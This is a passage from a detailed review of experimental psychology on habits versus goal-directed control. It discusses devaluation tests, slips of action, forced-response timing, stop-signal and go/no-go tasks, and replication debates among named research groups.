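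The brain result did not clearly replicate either. In the group trained for three days, the putamen as a whole responded less to the cues late in training than early. At the spot where Tricomi and colleagues had found their strongest effect, the response tended to increase, but not significantly (p = 0.059). Being in a scanner therefore does not by itself explain the 2009 result.

Anxiety is another possibility. Pool and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 199 of their volunteers and found the expected effect of training in those who scored low on a combined measure of anxiety, worry and isolation. Those who scored high seemed insensitive to devaluation after just one day of training. Since anxious people are less likely to volunteer for brain scans, the original sample may have consisted mostly of people in whom training makes a difference. But Pool and colleagues had not planned this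 analysis. Gera and colleagues saw a trend in the same direction that fell just short of significance (p = 0.059), and a later experiment in Málaga found no sign of the pattern.

### A fast habit, or a snack still wanted

The averages in these experiments suggest that most people were goal-directed, however long they had trained. But the same averages could arise if a few people stopped pressing almost entirely and the rest barely changed. To find out, Pool and colleagues gave each person a score, which they called the behavioural adaptation index:

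index = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

Each term is a rate of pressing, measured before or after devaluation. Suppose someone pressed three times a second for each snack during training. If they now press three times a second for the snack they still want and once a second for the other, their index is 2. If they still press three times a second for both, their index is 0, which Pool and colleagues take as a sign of habit.

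A statistical search for subgroups sorted the 306 people into a cluster of 94 who had clearly adjusted to the devaluation and a cluster of 212 who had adjusted little or not at all. The larger cluster included 68 percent of those trained for one day and 71 percent of those trained for three. Gera and colleagues likewise found that a minority in each group accounted for most of the devaluation effect, and classed most people as habitual.

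Pool and colleagues suggest that the task creates habits too quickly. If most people are already acting out of habit after 16 minutes of practice, another two days can't strengthen the habit much, and comparing one day of practice with three will show no difference. They name the interval schedule as one possible cause. On this view, the solution is a task that keeps people goal-directed longer at first, perhaps by using a ratio schedule.

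Vázquez-Millán and colleagues explain the same behaviour without appealing to habit. They think many people who kept pressing still wanted the snack, or at least had no reason to stop earning it. Besides those saving it for later, some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed to ask for another bowl or wanted to finish the experiment. Others may have pressed because they thought the point of the task was to get a high score, or because they had nothing else to do. All of these people would have an index near zero even though they were acting for a reason.

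Pool and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They were satisfied that the snack had become less pleasant, because average ratings had fallen sharply. But they acknowledged that volunteers knew they wouldn't have to eat the snacks they won, and that pressing a key took almost no effort. An agent who is indifferent between pressing and not pressing may well press, and the test cannot distinguish that indifference from a habit.

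Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite several experiments in which people kept working for something after having their fill of it. Hogarth and Chase let smokers smoke as much as they wanted, and the smokers still responded to cues associated with tobacco, apparently to have cigarettes for later. Another experiment found that stressed people kept responding for a food they had just eaten to fullness. Buabang and colleagues repeated it in 2023 but made the food taste bad instead, and both stressed and unstressed people rejected it.

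They also object on theoretical grounds to the idea that habits form quickly. A habit is useful because it lets people act with little effort in a setting that has proved stable. If habits formed within minutes, people would become inflexible before they could know whether the setting was stable. Even if one day of practice created a habit, three days should strengthen it, and a good test should detect the increase. Pool and colleagues would have to suppose that the habit is close to full strength after 16 minutes.

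### When the reward becomes a loss

To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues changed the task to use a reward that nobody would want to save for later. They recruited 123 students at the University of Málaga. The fractals, keys and interval schedule stayed much as before, but successful presses now produced a picture of a diamond or a gold bar, each adding to a payment of up to €15. One group practised for two blocks on one day and the other for twelve blocks over three days. Before the test, the researchers checked whether participants had learned which fractal went with which reward. They excluded the 16 who had not, leaving 107.

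A message in Spanish then announced a crisis and said that, from then on, acquiring gold would reduce the participant's money. Pressing for the devalued outcome therefore took away money participants had already earned, instead of earning them something they might be indifferent to.

One of the researchers' two registered predictions held. Devaluation had a very large effect on pressing, and the amount of training did not reliably alter it (p = 0.166). The other prediction, that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed cluster, failed because the analysis again found two. Unlike in the earlier experiments, most people were in the more sensitive cluster, with 71 there and 36 in the less sensitive one. Most of those 36 still had scores above zero, and on average they adjusted about as much as the people classed as goal-directed in the earlier experiments.

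If anything, more training made people more sensitive to devaluation, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. The more sensitive cluster contained 40 of the 52 overtrained people (77 percent) and 31 of the 55 with minimal training (56 percent). The researchers suspect that people who knew the task better were less confused by the announcement. If the task created strong habits in one day, it is hard to see why two more days would make people more flexible.

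The new experiment both made the outcome worse and gave people a reason to hold back, because every press now risked a loss. Someone with a moderately strong habit might act on it when pressing is free and suppress it when pressing costs money. The result shows that people can stop when it matters, but it doesn't prove that those who kept pressing for snacks had no habit. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison would have been fairer if they had also run a group on the original snack version. They also acknowledge that announcing a loss may itself encourage people to think about their goals, but point out that tasks that do show stronger habits after more practice have used announcements too.

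They also reanalysed the data from the older snack experiments. They measured how much more each person's liking had dropped for the devalued snack than for the other, and compared this with how much the person had changed their pressing. People with a larger difference tended to change their pressing more, with a rank correlation of 0.20 in the data of Pool and colleagues and 0.28 in those of Gera and colleagues. In the money version, the corresponding correlation between the difference in ratings and the change in pressing was 0.32. In both older experiments, the drop in people's hunger was unrelated to their pressing.

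In one of the two older datasets, from Gera and colleagues, people classed as habitual rated the devalued snack as more pleasant than other participants did, which suggests they still wanted it. In the other, from Pool and colleagues, they tended to rate the snack that had not been devalued as less pleasant, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Eating one snack may have put them off both. If so, they would have had equal reason to press for each, and their index would have been close to zero even without a habit.

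These correlations show that incomplete devaluation contaminated the measure, but they are too weak to show that it explains most of the apparent habits. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in people's rankings. Ratings of pleasantness are crude, so the true relation may be stronger. Even so, most differences between people remain unexplained, and some could be due to habit.

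Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found a flaw in the index. Some of their participants never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test, yet the analysis placed them in the insensitive cluster because they had pressed so rarely during training that their pressing could not fall by much. Someone who goes from one press every ten seconds to none, while their pressing for the other reward stays the same, has an index of only 0.1. A person who almost stops pressing for both snacks also scores near zero, although being too full for either is a good reason to stop. Gera and colleagues had therefore recalculated the index for anyone whose pressing for both had dropped by more than 90 percent.

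### How much practice would be enough

Researchers can use brain recordings to look for habits without relying entirely on behaviour in the test, but so far the recordings do not clearly favour either side. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) report that activity in this region, which Tricomi and colleagues had linked to habit, differs between the two kinds of control.

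Gera and colleagues found their clearest signals in brain regions associated with goal-directed control. People trained for three days tended to stay goal-directed if part of their caudate, which lies next to the putamen, responded more strongly to the cues as each day went on. This fits the view that persistence in such tasks reflects weak goal-directed control at least as much as a strong habit.

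Three days may also be far too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days (range 18 to 254) to form a new everyday habit. The preprint *Habits Need Time* takes the same position as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, arguing that limited training leaves people under goal-directed control and that apparent habits after short training probably reflect faults in the test.

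Besides its length, laboratory practice differs from daily life in its timing and setting. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that experimenters usually pack practice into a few dense sessions, although habits form more readily when practice is spread out. Participants also practise in an unfamiliar room at a time the experimenter chooses. A cinema-goer, by contrast, has bought popcorn on many separate evenings, in the same kind of place and without anyone asking them to. The paper presents a new procedure meant to remove these obstacles and reports that it can induce habits in people.

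Even a well-established habit might not show up in the snack task. Volunteers respond at their own pace and only need to stop pressing to act on their goals. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think this gives people time to notice a habitual impulse and suppress it. In the speeded tests they cite, extra practice did produce more habitual errors.

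## Slips of action and trained responses under time pressure

In the slips-of-action task, people have about a second to decide whether to make a practised response or hold it back. De Wit and colleagues developed the task with pictures of fruit, and Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, used a version with animals. A closed box appears on screen with an animal on its front, say a flamingo, and the player presses a left or a right key. One key reveals another animal inside, say a donkey, and earns points, while the other reveals an empty box. There are six boxes, each with its own animal inside, and the left key is correct for three of them and the right key for the other three. Players see each box 16 times and learn by trial and error which key to press.

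Players then take a short memory test. They see two open boxes, with a cross over one of the animals, and must press the key that used to earn the other animal.

The test for slips comes next and has nine blocks. At the start of each block, players see the six animals from inside the boxes for five seconds, two of them crossed out. Players now lose points if they earn a crossed-out animal. The closed boxes then appear one at a time, for one second each. Players should press the correct key for the four boxes whose contents are still valuable and do nothing for the other two. For example, if the donkey is crossed out, a player who sees the flamingo must remember that this box holds the donkey and that earning it now loses points, and so not press a key. Pressing anyway is a slip of action. As in an extinction test, players get no feedback that could teach them anything new.

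The usual score is the difference between two proportions:

sensitivity to devaluation = P(press | still valuable) − P(press | devalued)

A low score can have several causes, though researchers read it as a sign of habit and a high score as a sign of goal-directed control. The test has 108 trials, so if every box comes up equally often, players should hold back on 36 of them. Three imaginary players, Anna, Ben and Carla, always press for the valuable boxes but also press on 12 of those 36 trials, so each scores 0.67. Only Anna's score reflects an unusually strong habit. She knows what is in every box, but seeing the flamingo sets off her practised press. Ben has forgotten what two of the six boxes contain and presses whenever he is unsure. Carla remembers everything and feels no stronger an urge to press than most people, but she is slow to cancel a movement once she has begun it.

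Memory seems to matter. Among the 28 healthy volunteers whom Sjoerds and colleagues tested, those with better visual short-term memory tended to show more goal-directed control. Ben could pass the earlier memory test and still forget which box the donkey was in, because that test checks only whether he knows which key earned the donkey. The score is still somewhat related to everyday life. Watson and colleagues cite a study in which people who did worse on the task also reported that using a new front door key took more of their attention.

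### Slips in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat rituals that they often describe as senseless but feel unable to stop, which suggests that the disorder may involve excessive habits. Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Disruption in the balance between goal-directed behavior and habit learning*, compared 21 patients with 30 healthy people on tasks of this kind. The patients were less sensitive to devaluation, made more slips and knew less about which response had earned which outcome. According to the review *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, the patients with the poorest knowledge of outcomes were the least sensitive to devaluation.

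The correlation between knowledge and slips fits two readings. Patients may form unusually strong links between cues and responses, which make them lose track of what their responses achieve. Or they may be poor at learning about outcomes, or at using what they have learned, and so fall back on links of ordinary strength.

A task in which nobody can form a habit would help to separate the two readings, because patients should do as well as anyone else on it if excessive habits are their whole problem. The review describes a decision-making task of this kind on which patients still had trouble with goal-directed control, which favours the second reading. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reaches a similar conclusion from brain scans, in which patients' excessive habits were associated with overactivity in the caudate, a region that earlier studies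 had tied to goal-directed behaviour. The scans are weaker evidence, since a region can be unusually active without causing the problem.

The two readings may be compatible. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* suggests that weak goal-directed control may allow patients to rely more on habit. In that case, their slips would come from real habits, but the number of slips would be a poor measure of how strong those habits were.

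### Which outcome the person was working for

Ben might not be acting out of habit. Every animal is worth the same during training, so a player who wants points need only learn that the flamingo goes with the right key, and can ignore the donkey. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, argue that a devaluation test is valid only if it is sensitive enough and targets the outcomes that might control the behaviour. They ran three experiments modelled on earlier work by de Wit and colleagues but tested people's knowledge of different outcomes. In all three, people whose responses seemed habitual knew about outcomes that could have guided those responses. This doesn't prove that the knowledge guided the responses, but someone who slips might still be pursuing points and not have noticed that this press now loses them.

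Watson and colleagues designed their symmetrical revaluation task so that players had to learn the outcomes from the start. Players control a skateboarder who collects ice creams from four vans and four scooters. There are four kinds of ice cream, and each vehicle always carries the same kind. Before each block, players learn which two kinds earn a point and which two lose one. When a vehicle appears, they have 600 milliseconds to press the space bar. The ice cream comes into view only after that, so they must remember what the vehicle carries.

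Vans and scooters appear in separate blocks during training. The two kinds of ice cream that earn points in the van blocks always lose them in the scooter blocks, and vice versa. The correct response to each vehicle therefore stays the same throughout training, even though every ice cream earns points half the time and loses them the other half. In the test, vans and scooters appear together, the valuable ice creams vary from block to block, and players no longer see what they have collected.

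| | Ice cream now earns a point | Ice cream now loses a point |
|---|---|---|
| Player practised pressing for this vehicle | Still valuable: press | Devalued: hold back |
| Player practised not pressing for this vehicle | Upvalued: press | Still not valuable: hold back |

Someone who is too quick to press will make mistakes with every vehicle in the right-hand column. Among these, players have practised pressing only for the devalued vehicles, so extra mistakes with those vehicles suggest habit. Watson and colleagues found such mistakes in both of their experiments, with 28 and 39 people in the analyses. Players also missed upvalued ice creams more often than still-valuable ones. When they had time to answer, they matched vehicles to ice creams almost perfectly, so ordinary forgetting does not explain their errors.

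More practice did not change how often players made these errors. In the first experiment, players saw some vehicles 96 times and others 32 times. In the second, which lasted eight days, they saw some 518 times and others 74 times. After the eight days, players rated their responses to the most familiar vehicles as more automatic, at an average of 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.8 for the less familiar ones. Players who rated their most practised responses as more automatic also made more slips with those vehicles (r = 0.48), though the shorter experiment showed no such relation. Automaticity ratings may therefore help predict who will slip, even though seven times as much practice raised the ratings without producing more slips.

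The design controls for a general tendency to press, but not for Carla's difficulty in cancelling a movement. That difficulty would show up mainly with vehicles for which she had practised pressing, just as a strong habit would. The upvalued vehicles help distinguish the two, because missing one cannot be a failure to stop a press. However, players may have formed a habit of not pressing for those vehicles, or may have needed longer than 600 milliseconds to remember what the vehicles carried, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge.

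Slips can also appear after little practice. In Wood and Mitchell's *Action Slips* (2025), people learned to move a joystick one way on a green screen to earn jelly beans and the other way on a blue screen to earn Pringles. In the test, a picture of a snack showed which way to move, and the screen colour signalled only when to move. People made more mistakes when the colour had been paired with the other direction in training. But the 66 people who had done 24 training trials were affected about as much as the 66 who had done 240. Either two dozen trials are enough to create a habit in so simple a task, or these slips are not habits. When people had more time between the picture and the colour, only the group with longer training still slipped, which looks more like habit, but the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. In another experiment, Wood and Mitchell showed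 both snacks and crossed one out, as in a devaluation task, and found no significant slips.

### A response forced at a set moment

Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, propose that a cue can lead a person to prepare a habitual response without carrying it out. If the person has time to prepare a better response, they replace the habitual one before they move, so an observer never sees it. To detect it, the experimenter has to control exactly how long people have between seeing the cue and responding.

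Twenty-two volunteers learned to press one of four keys for each of four letters of the Phoenician alphabet. Over four days they completed 4,000 trials, responding as fast as they could, and cut their average reaction time by 81 milliseconds. On the fifth day the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the letters. Volunteers practised the new arrangement, with no time limit, until they had answered correctly five times in a row for every letter. This took them 44 trials on average, compared with 40 when the same people learned a different set of letters and had the keys swapped almost at once. By this measure, four days of practice had not produced a habit.

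The volunteers then heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared at an unpredictable moment, from 1,200 milliseconds before the fourth tone up to the tone itself. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people were guessing, and each key had a one-in-four chance. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days pressed the old key for the swapped letters more often than chance. With more time, they increasingly pressed the new key instead. After minimal practice, people never pressed the old key more often than chance.

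In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the gap was 7 points. Half of the volunteers did the four-day condition first, then the minimal-practice condition with different letters. They showed no sign of habit in the second condition, so familiarity with the task alone does not explain the result.

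Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person works out both responses in parallel. The old response becomes ready at time *A* after the letter appears, and the new one at time *B*, which is usually later and varies more from trial to trial. The person prepares the old response as soon as it is ready and replaces it when the new one arrives. If they have to move in between, they press the old key. Leaving aside guesses and occasional lapses,

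P(old response at time *t*) = P(*A* ≤ *t*) × P(*B* > *t*)

Suppose that at 450 milliseconds the old response is ready on 90 percent of trials and the new one on 40 percent. The person presses the old key on 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, of trials. If by 900 milliseconds the old response is always ready and the new one is ready on 98 percent of trials, the person presses the old key on only 2 percent. The model with a hidden habit fitted the data better than a model without one for 17 of the 22 volunteers after four days of practice, but for only one of them after minimal practice.

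In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials. They made more old responses at short preparation times than the four-day group, and the habit model fitted all 14 of them better. They had become faster at preparing the old response, but the time they needed to produce the new one had not changed reliably. This left a longer gap in which the old response could slip out. When the researchers adjusted the four-day model for this extra speed alone, its predictions closely matched the 20-day results. Practice may therefore make a habit more visible without making it harder to override.

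Under this model, a forced-response test could also separate the two readings of the findings on obsessive-compulsive disorder. If patients' habits were excessive, they should prepare the old response on more trials, or sooner, than healthy people. If their goal-directed control were weak, they should prepare the old response at the usual time and the new one late. Both problems would produce more slips in a task with a single one-second deadline, but the curves over time would differ.

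### Does time pressure reveal habits in a devaluation test?

Several laboratories have replicated Hardwick and colleagues' central result, but they disagree about what it means, partly because the volunteers wanted to be correct throughout the experiment and only the correct key changed. Buabang and colleagues, who obtained the same pattern in 2023, explain such slips as goal-directed actions based on old contingencies. On their account, someone in a hurry may still be choosing a key for what it achieves, but using the old rule.

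Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same training, then tested one with devaluation and the other with swapped responses. Over six days and 1,440 trials, people learned whether to contact each of four organisations by telephone or by bicycle to earn a game character a picture of either nature or people. The researchers then told 29 of them that the character was bored with one of the two kinds of picture, so they should no longer respond to earn it. For the other 28, two of the organisations switched their preferred response. Both groups had to respond on a tone, with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

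The earlier result was replicated with swapped responses. People made the old response about 28 percentage points more often when they had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare than when they had more than 1.1 seconds. With devaluation, preparation time made little difference. People held back on about 83 percent of the devalued trials even at the shortest preparation times. Unwanted presses became slightly more common with more time, although much of that increase came from two people who did the opposite of what the instructions said.

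Rafei and colleagues also calculated a habit index, one minus the sensitivity score given earlier, to allow for people's general willingness to press. For the swapped responses they used a close equivalent. On this measure, habit declined with preparation time in both tests. From the shortest preparation times to the longest, the index fell from 0.50 to about 0.10 with swapped responses, but only from 0.38 to about 0.32 with devaluation.

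Part of the explanation is that people who are short of time can choose not to respond. Doing nothing is correct on half the trials in the devaluation test, and when people had the least time to prepare, they did nothing on more than a fifth of the trials where the outcome was still valuable. When responses are swapped instead, doing nothing is never correct. Another part is that people in the devaluation group got worse at matching organisations to their outcomes, from 93 percent correct at the start of training to 79 percent at the end. The researchers retaught the outcomes before the test, but people whose knowledge had been poor still tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes. Some of them were probably acting on a mistaken belief about what they would get, as De Houwer and colleagues would expect.

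The comparison had no group with minimal practice, so some of the early errors with swapped responses may not come from practice. It also allowed only two responses, so a random error on a swapped trial looks the same as a habitual one.

Other experiments support the idea that preparing a response and starting it are separate processes. Rafei and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Du and Haith, who compared switching to a new response with withholding one, both under time pressure and after one day of training. Habits were much clearer when people had to switch. Long practice made people worse at withholding only for associations they had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Martínez-López and colleagues found that forced-response and devaluation tests each give reliable scores, but that the scores do not agree with each other. Someone who slips often on one test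 will therefore not necessarily slip often on the other.

People may also be able to restrain a habit before they have had time to think. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press whichever of four keys matched a target. The researchers didn't tell participants that in some blocks the targets repeated a sequence of twelve positions. Sometimes two targets appeared together and people could choose either. One was rewarded 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The next step in the practised sequence led to the better target on some of these trials and to the worse one on others.

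The more often people had repeated the sequence, the more it influenced their choices. But they relied on it when it led to the better target and held it back when it led to the worse one. Wagner and colleagues conclude that people adjust the influence of a habit to the situation. This is hard to reconcile with a simple race in which the habit determines every response until the goal-directed one is ready. The effect of repetition also bears on whether habits vary in strength or are simply present or absent, which Hardwick and colleagues could not determine from their data.

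### When deliberation is worth the delay

In these experiments, a tone or a deadline sets how long a person has to respond. Usually people and animals set their own pace and need some way to decide whether to stop and think. A rat learning a maze often pauses at a junction and looks one way and then the other, but it pauses much less after long practice. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) treat such pauses as deliberation and ask when they are worth the time.

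In their model, the habit system stores a cached value for each action, along with how uncertain that value is. Deliberation reveals an action's true value but takes time. Learning the true value helps only if it changes the choice, either because an action that looked second-best proves better or because the apparent favourite proves worse. The average improvement the agent can expect from finding out is called the value of perfect information, or VPI. The cost is the reward the agent could have earned in the meantime:

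deliberate about an action if VPI > average reward per second × seconds of deliberation

Suppose the left key has a cached value of 6 points and the right key 5, but the right key's true value is equally likely to be 2 or 8. Learning that it is 8 gains the agent 2 points, because it will switch keys, while learning that it is 2 gains nothing. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 1 point. If deliberation takes half a second and the agent normally earns 1 point a second, it forgoes half a point by deliberating, which is less than the VPI, so deliberation is worthwhile. At 3 points a second it loses 1.5 points, and does better to press the left key immediately.

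Keramati and colleagues simulated a rat pressing a lever for food. After 40 training trials, the cached values were still uncertain enough to justify deliberation, and pressing fell as soon as the food was devalued. After 240 trials, the agent had stopped deliberating, so devaluation did not immediately reduce pressing. With two levers that earned different but equally good foods, the agent kept deliberating however long it trained. When two options are nearly equal, even a small error in their cached values could make the worse one look better. This may explain why rats that choose between two actions for two foods often stay goal-directed.

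The model handles instructions less well. An agent decides whether to deliberate by consulting its cached values, and a cross over a donkey on a screen does not change those values. An overtrained agent would therefore act without deliberating, yet most people adjust to such an announcement right away if they have enough time to respond. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can fail when information, such as a verbal instruction, reaches only the goal-directed system. To explain the human experiments, the model would need another signal that the agent's cached values may be out of date.

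### If habits are present but usually overridden

A claim about hidden habits is useful only if some result could count against it. The forced-response experiment meets this standard because the model predicts when the old response should appear, and the response does not appear at that moment in people who have barely practised. The evidence for hidden habits is weaker in devaluation tests. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that the volunteers in de Wit's overtraining experiments may have prepared the practised press each time and then not made it. That would explain why extra practice had no effect, but when Rafei and colleagues added time pressure to a devaluation test, they found only a slight trace of habit.

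If the model is right, whether a response depends on its outcome can change within half a second. The same volunteer, seeing the same letter, may press the old key at 400 milliseconds and the new one at 900. A test with no time limit captures only the later response. The volunteer is trying to press the correct key both times, so the change of key is not a sign of divided goals.

Latent habits should matter most when people must act quickly. Hardwick and colleagues suggest, for example, that a driver avoiding a hazard may do what worked in their old car. They also expect such habits to emerge under stress, but *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* reports that acute stress neither strengthened habitual control nor weakened goal-directed control in a test that set trained responses against goals. Rafei and colleagues suggest that people trying to change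 a habit may find it easier to replace a response, for instance by chewing gum instead of smoking, than to withhold it. Their experiments involved key presses in a game and did not test this with smoking.

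## Withholding a response: go/no-go and stop-signal tasks

Carla, the imaginary player who was slow to cancel a movement, slipped as often as Anna, whose habit was unusually strong. Researchers can tell such people apart by measuring stopping separately. The volunteers in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, for example, did a stop-signal task as well as a slips-of-action test.

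The stop-signal task and the simpler go/no-go task are popular measures of response inhibition. In a go/no-go task, a person presses a key for one signal, say the letter K, and does nothing for another, say L. Signals to press are often much more frequent, so pressing becomes the default. The score is the proportion of no-go trials on which the person presses anyway. In a stop-signal task, every trial begins with a signal to respond, such as an arrow pointing left or right. On a minority of trials, a cross replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person must cancel the press they are already preparing.

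### The race between going and stopping

Psychologists usually describe both tasks as a race. In the stop-signal task, the arrow starts a go process and the cross starts a stop process, and the person presses the key only if the go process finishes first. Researchers can't time a successful stop directly, because there is no key press to measure, but the race model lets them work out how long stopping takes from how often people fail to stop.

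Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, recommend adjusting the delay before the stop signal during the task. The computer lengthens the delay, often by 50 milliseconds, each time the person stops, and shortens it each time they fail. Good and poor stoppers both end up failing on about half of the stop trials, but good stoppers can stop after longer delays.

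Suppose a volunteer responds on all 200 trials that have no stop signal, and also responds on 45 percent of the trials that have one. The model assumes that the stop signal does not alter the go process, so the presses that escape should be the fastest 45 percent. If the researcher ranks the 200 ordinary responses by speed, the 90th (0.45 × 200) marks the moment at which the stop process finishes. If that response took 480 milliseconds and the stop signal came 250 milliseconds after the arrow on average, then

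stopping time = 480 − 250 = 230 milliseconds

This estimate can go wrong in several ways. People may wait to see whether a stop signal is coming, so Verbruggen and colleagues advise presenting one on only a quarter of trials. If a person's failed stops are slower than their ordinary responses, the assumption behind the estimate does not hold, and researchers should not calculate it. On some trials the stop process may never start, perhaps because the person missed the signal. The usual calculation counts these lapses as slow stopping, so Carla could get a poor score because she stops slowly or because her attention wanders.

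### Green for stop, red for go

In these tasks, people usually withhold a response they learned only minutes earlier. To test a much older one, Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, used the meanings of green and red at traffic lights. Fifty students saw pictures of lights for 400 milliseconds each and had to either press a key before the light disappeared or withhold the press. Each student did two phases, with the colors' meanings reversed between them and the order varied between students. Half saw green and red lights, which had their usual meanings in one phase, and the other half saw blue and purple. In each phase, 100 of the 120 trials required a press.

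The students held back less accurately when green meant stop than when red did. Swapping blue and purple made no reliable difference, so switching rules did not by itself cause the difficulty. But students held back for green about as well as others did for blue or purple, which suggested that red had helped more than green had hurt. Ceceli and colleagues later compared larger groups from their next two experiments and found that green did reduce accuracy. Students correctly held back on 64.3 percent of trials when green meant stop, compared with 74.1 percent when purple did (p = 0.009).

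Those two experiments, with 100 students each, also tested ways of overcoming the old meanings. Everyone began with the usual mapping or its blue-and-purple equivalent. In the first experiment, the experimenter showed half of the students their score just before the reversal. With the traffic-light colours, this did not reduce the drop in how well they held back (p = 0.513), but it helped them keep pressing accurately when red meant go. In the second, the feedback group saw their score and then received a surprise $5 bill, which the experimenter said they had earned by their performance. Their ability to hold back fell less than that of students who got neither (p = 0.005 for the difference). It may still have fallen a little, since the remaining drop was close to significance (p = 0.067).

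Ceceli and colleagues conclude that the score and the money together broke a habit and restored goal-directed control. Everyone in the feedback group got the money regardless of how well they had done, and nobody promised them more. Some may still have hoped for another payment, or wanted to please the experimenter who had paid them. No group received money without a score, so the money alone may have been enough.

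It is also debatable whether the students were acting out of habit. The correct response changed but being correct was worth as much as before, as when Hardwick and colleagues swapped the keys for two letters. The students had not practised this response either, since drivers do not press a computer key when a light turns green. Ceceli and colleagues suggest that the colours evoke a general tendency to approach or avoid, which people express by pressing or not pressing. Their experiments are good evidence that an old meaning can interfere with a new instruction, and that people can reduce the interference when they have more reason to try.

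### Pressing for a reward, holding still to avoid a loss

A cue can also make it harder to hold back because of what it predicts, even if people have never practised a response to it. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) showed 47 adults four abstract patterns, 60 times each. After each pattern, a circle appeared on the left or right of the screen, and people could press the key for that side or do nothing. Two patterns offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a risk of losing £1. Within each pair, one pattern called for a press and the other for holding still. People had to learn the correct choice for each pattern by trial and error. The correct choice won the pound, or avoided losing it, 80 percent of the time, and the wrong choice did so 20 percent of the time.

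They learned to press for a reward more easily than to press to avoid a loss. With holding still it was the other way round, and they did better when avoiding a loss than when earning a reward. A later study of two drugs, *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, found the same pattern and reports these success rates:

| Correct response | To win a reward | To avoid a loss |
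|---|---|---|
| Press | 94% | 82% |
| Hold still | 54% | 79% |

The table includes people who had taken either drug, but those who took a placebo also held still for a reward on only 54 percent of trials.

Guitart-Masip and colleagues found no reliable overall difference between learning from rewards and learning from losses. People had trouble when they had to hold still to win a reward or act to avoid a loss. Those who failed to hold still for a pound probably wanted the pound and were able to hold still, since the same people readily pressed to win a pound and held still fairly well to avoid losing one.

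They explain this with a model in which a person learns how much reward pressing and holding still each bring, and also how much reward to expect after each pattern, whatever they do. The second kind of learning is Pavlovian, meaning that it concerns what a signal predicts and not what a response achieves. The model compares two quantities:

pull towards pressing = value of pressing + *b* + π × value of the pattern

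pull towards holding still = value of holding still

Here *b* is a constant preference for pressing, and π sets how strongly the pattern's own value affects the choice. Suppose someone has learned that, for the pattern that rewards stillness, holding still is worth 0.8 pounds on average and pressing 0.2. If they nearly always hold still, the pattern comes to be worth about 0.8. With *b* at 0.2 and π at 0.5, the pull towards pressing is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.8, which equals the pull towards holding still. Getting better at the task has raised the pattern's value, which makes it harder for the person to keep still.

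This model fitted better than the alternatives, including one in which people were just unequally sensitive to rewards and losses. It also explains behaviour like that of the pigeon that kept pecking at a food signal even though pecking cancelled the food. Neither the pigeon nor the volunteers need a habit to act this way, because the urge to respond comes from the promise of reward, not from practice.

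The table's very low success rate for holding still may owe a good deal to difficulty in learning the rule. A volunteer who happened to win a pound with an early press might have kept pressing and never found out that holding still paid better. In an earlier version of the task, Guitart-Masip and colleagues told people the correct responses and trained them thoroughly. The prospect of a loss still interfered with pressing, but the prospect of a reward did not interfere with holding still.

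The bias also seems to depend on how the cues are set up. In *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping*, no cue at the start of a trial linked a particular response to a reward or a loss, and people stopped about equally well whether a reward or a loss was at stake. The 2024 paper *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* reports that emotional faces as cues weakened the bias. This suggests that the bias isn't due to a general lack of interest in rewards for keeping still, because changing the cues should then make little difference.

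### When stopping becomes automatic

In most go/no-go tasks, the same signal means stop throughout, so people can learn a direct link between that signal and stopping. Researchers often treat a successful stop as a sign of deliberate control, but it could also come from this link. Verbruggen and Logan (2008), in *Automatic and controlled response inhibition*, tested whether people learn it.

In their first experiment, 16 volunteers read words and pressed the space bar for some categories but not others, such as living things but not objects. After the volunteers had seen each word 16 times, the researchers reversed the rule and added new words. At first, people pressed faster for the old words than for the new ones, probably because they had practised sorting them. By the third block after the reversal, the old words slowed them down. They took 546 milliseconds to press for words that had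 once meant stop, and 517 milliseconds for the new words.

In the second experiment, 24 people spent 20 blocks sorting words by one rule, such as living or non-living, and then sorted the same words by size. The new rule changed the correct response for some words but not others. People took 576 milliseconds to press for words that had previously meant stop, compared with 547 for words that had always meant press. When they had to hold back, they wrongly pressed for 10.2 percent of the words that had previously meant press, compared with 5.2 percent of those that had always meant stop. Since the old rule no longer applied, they must have learned something about the individual words.

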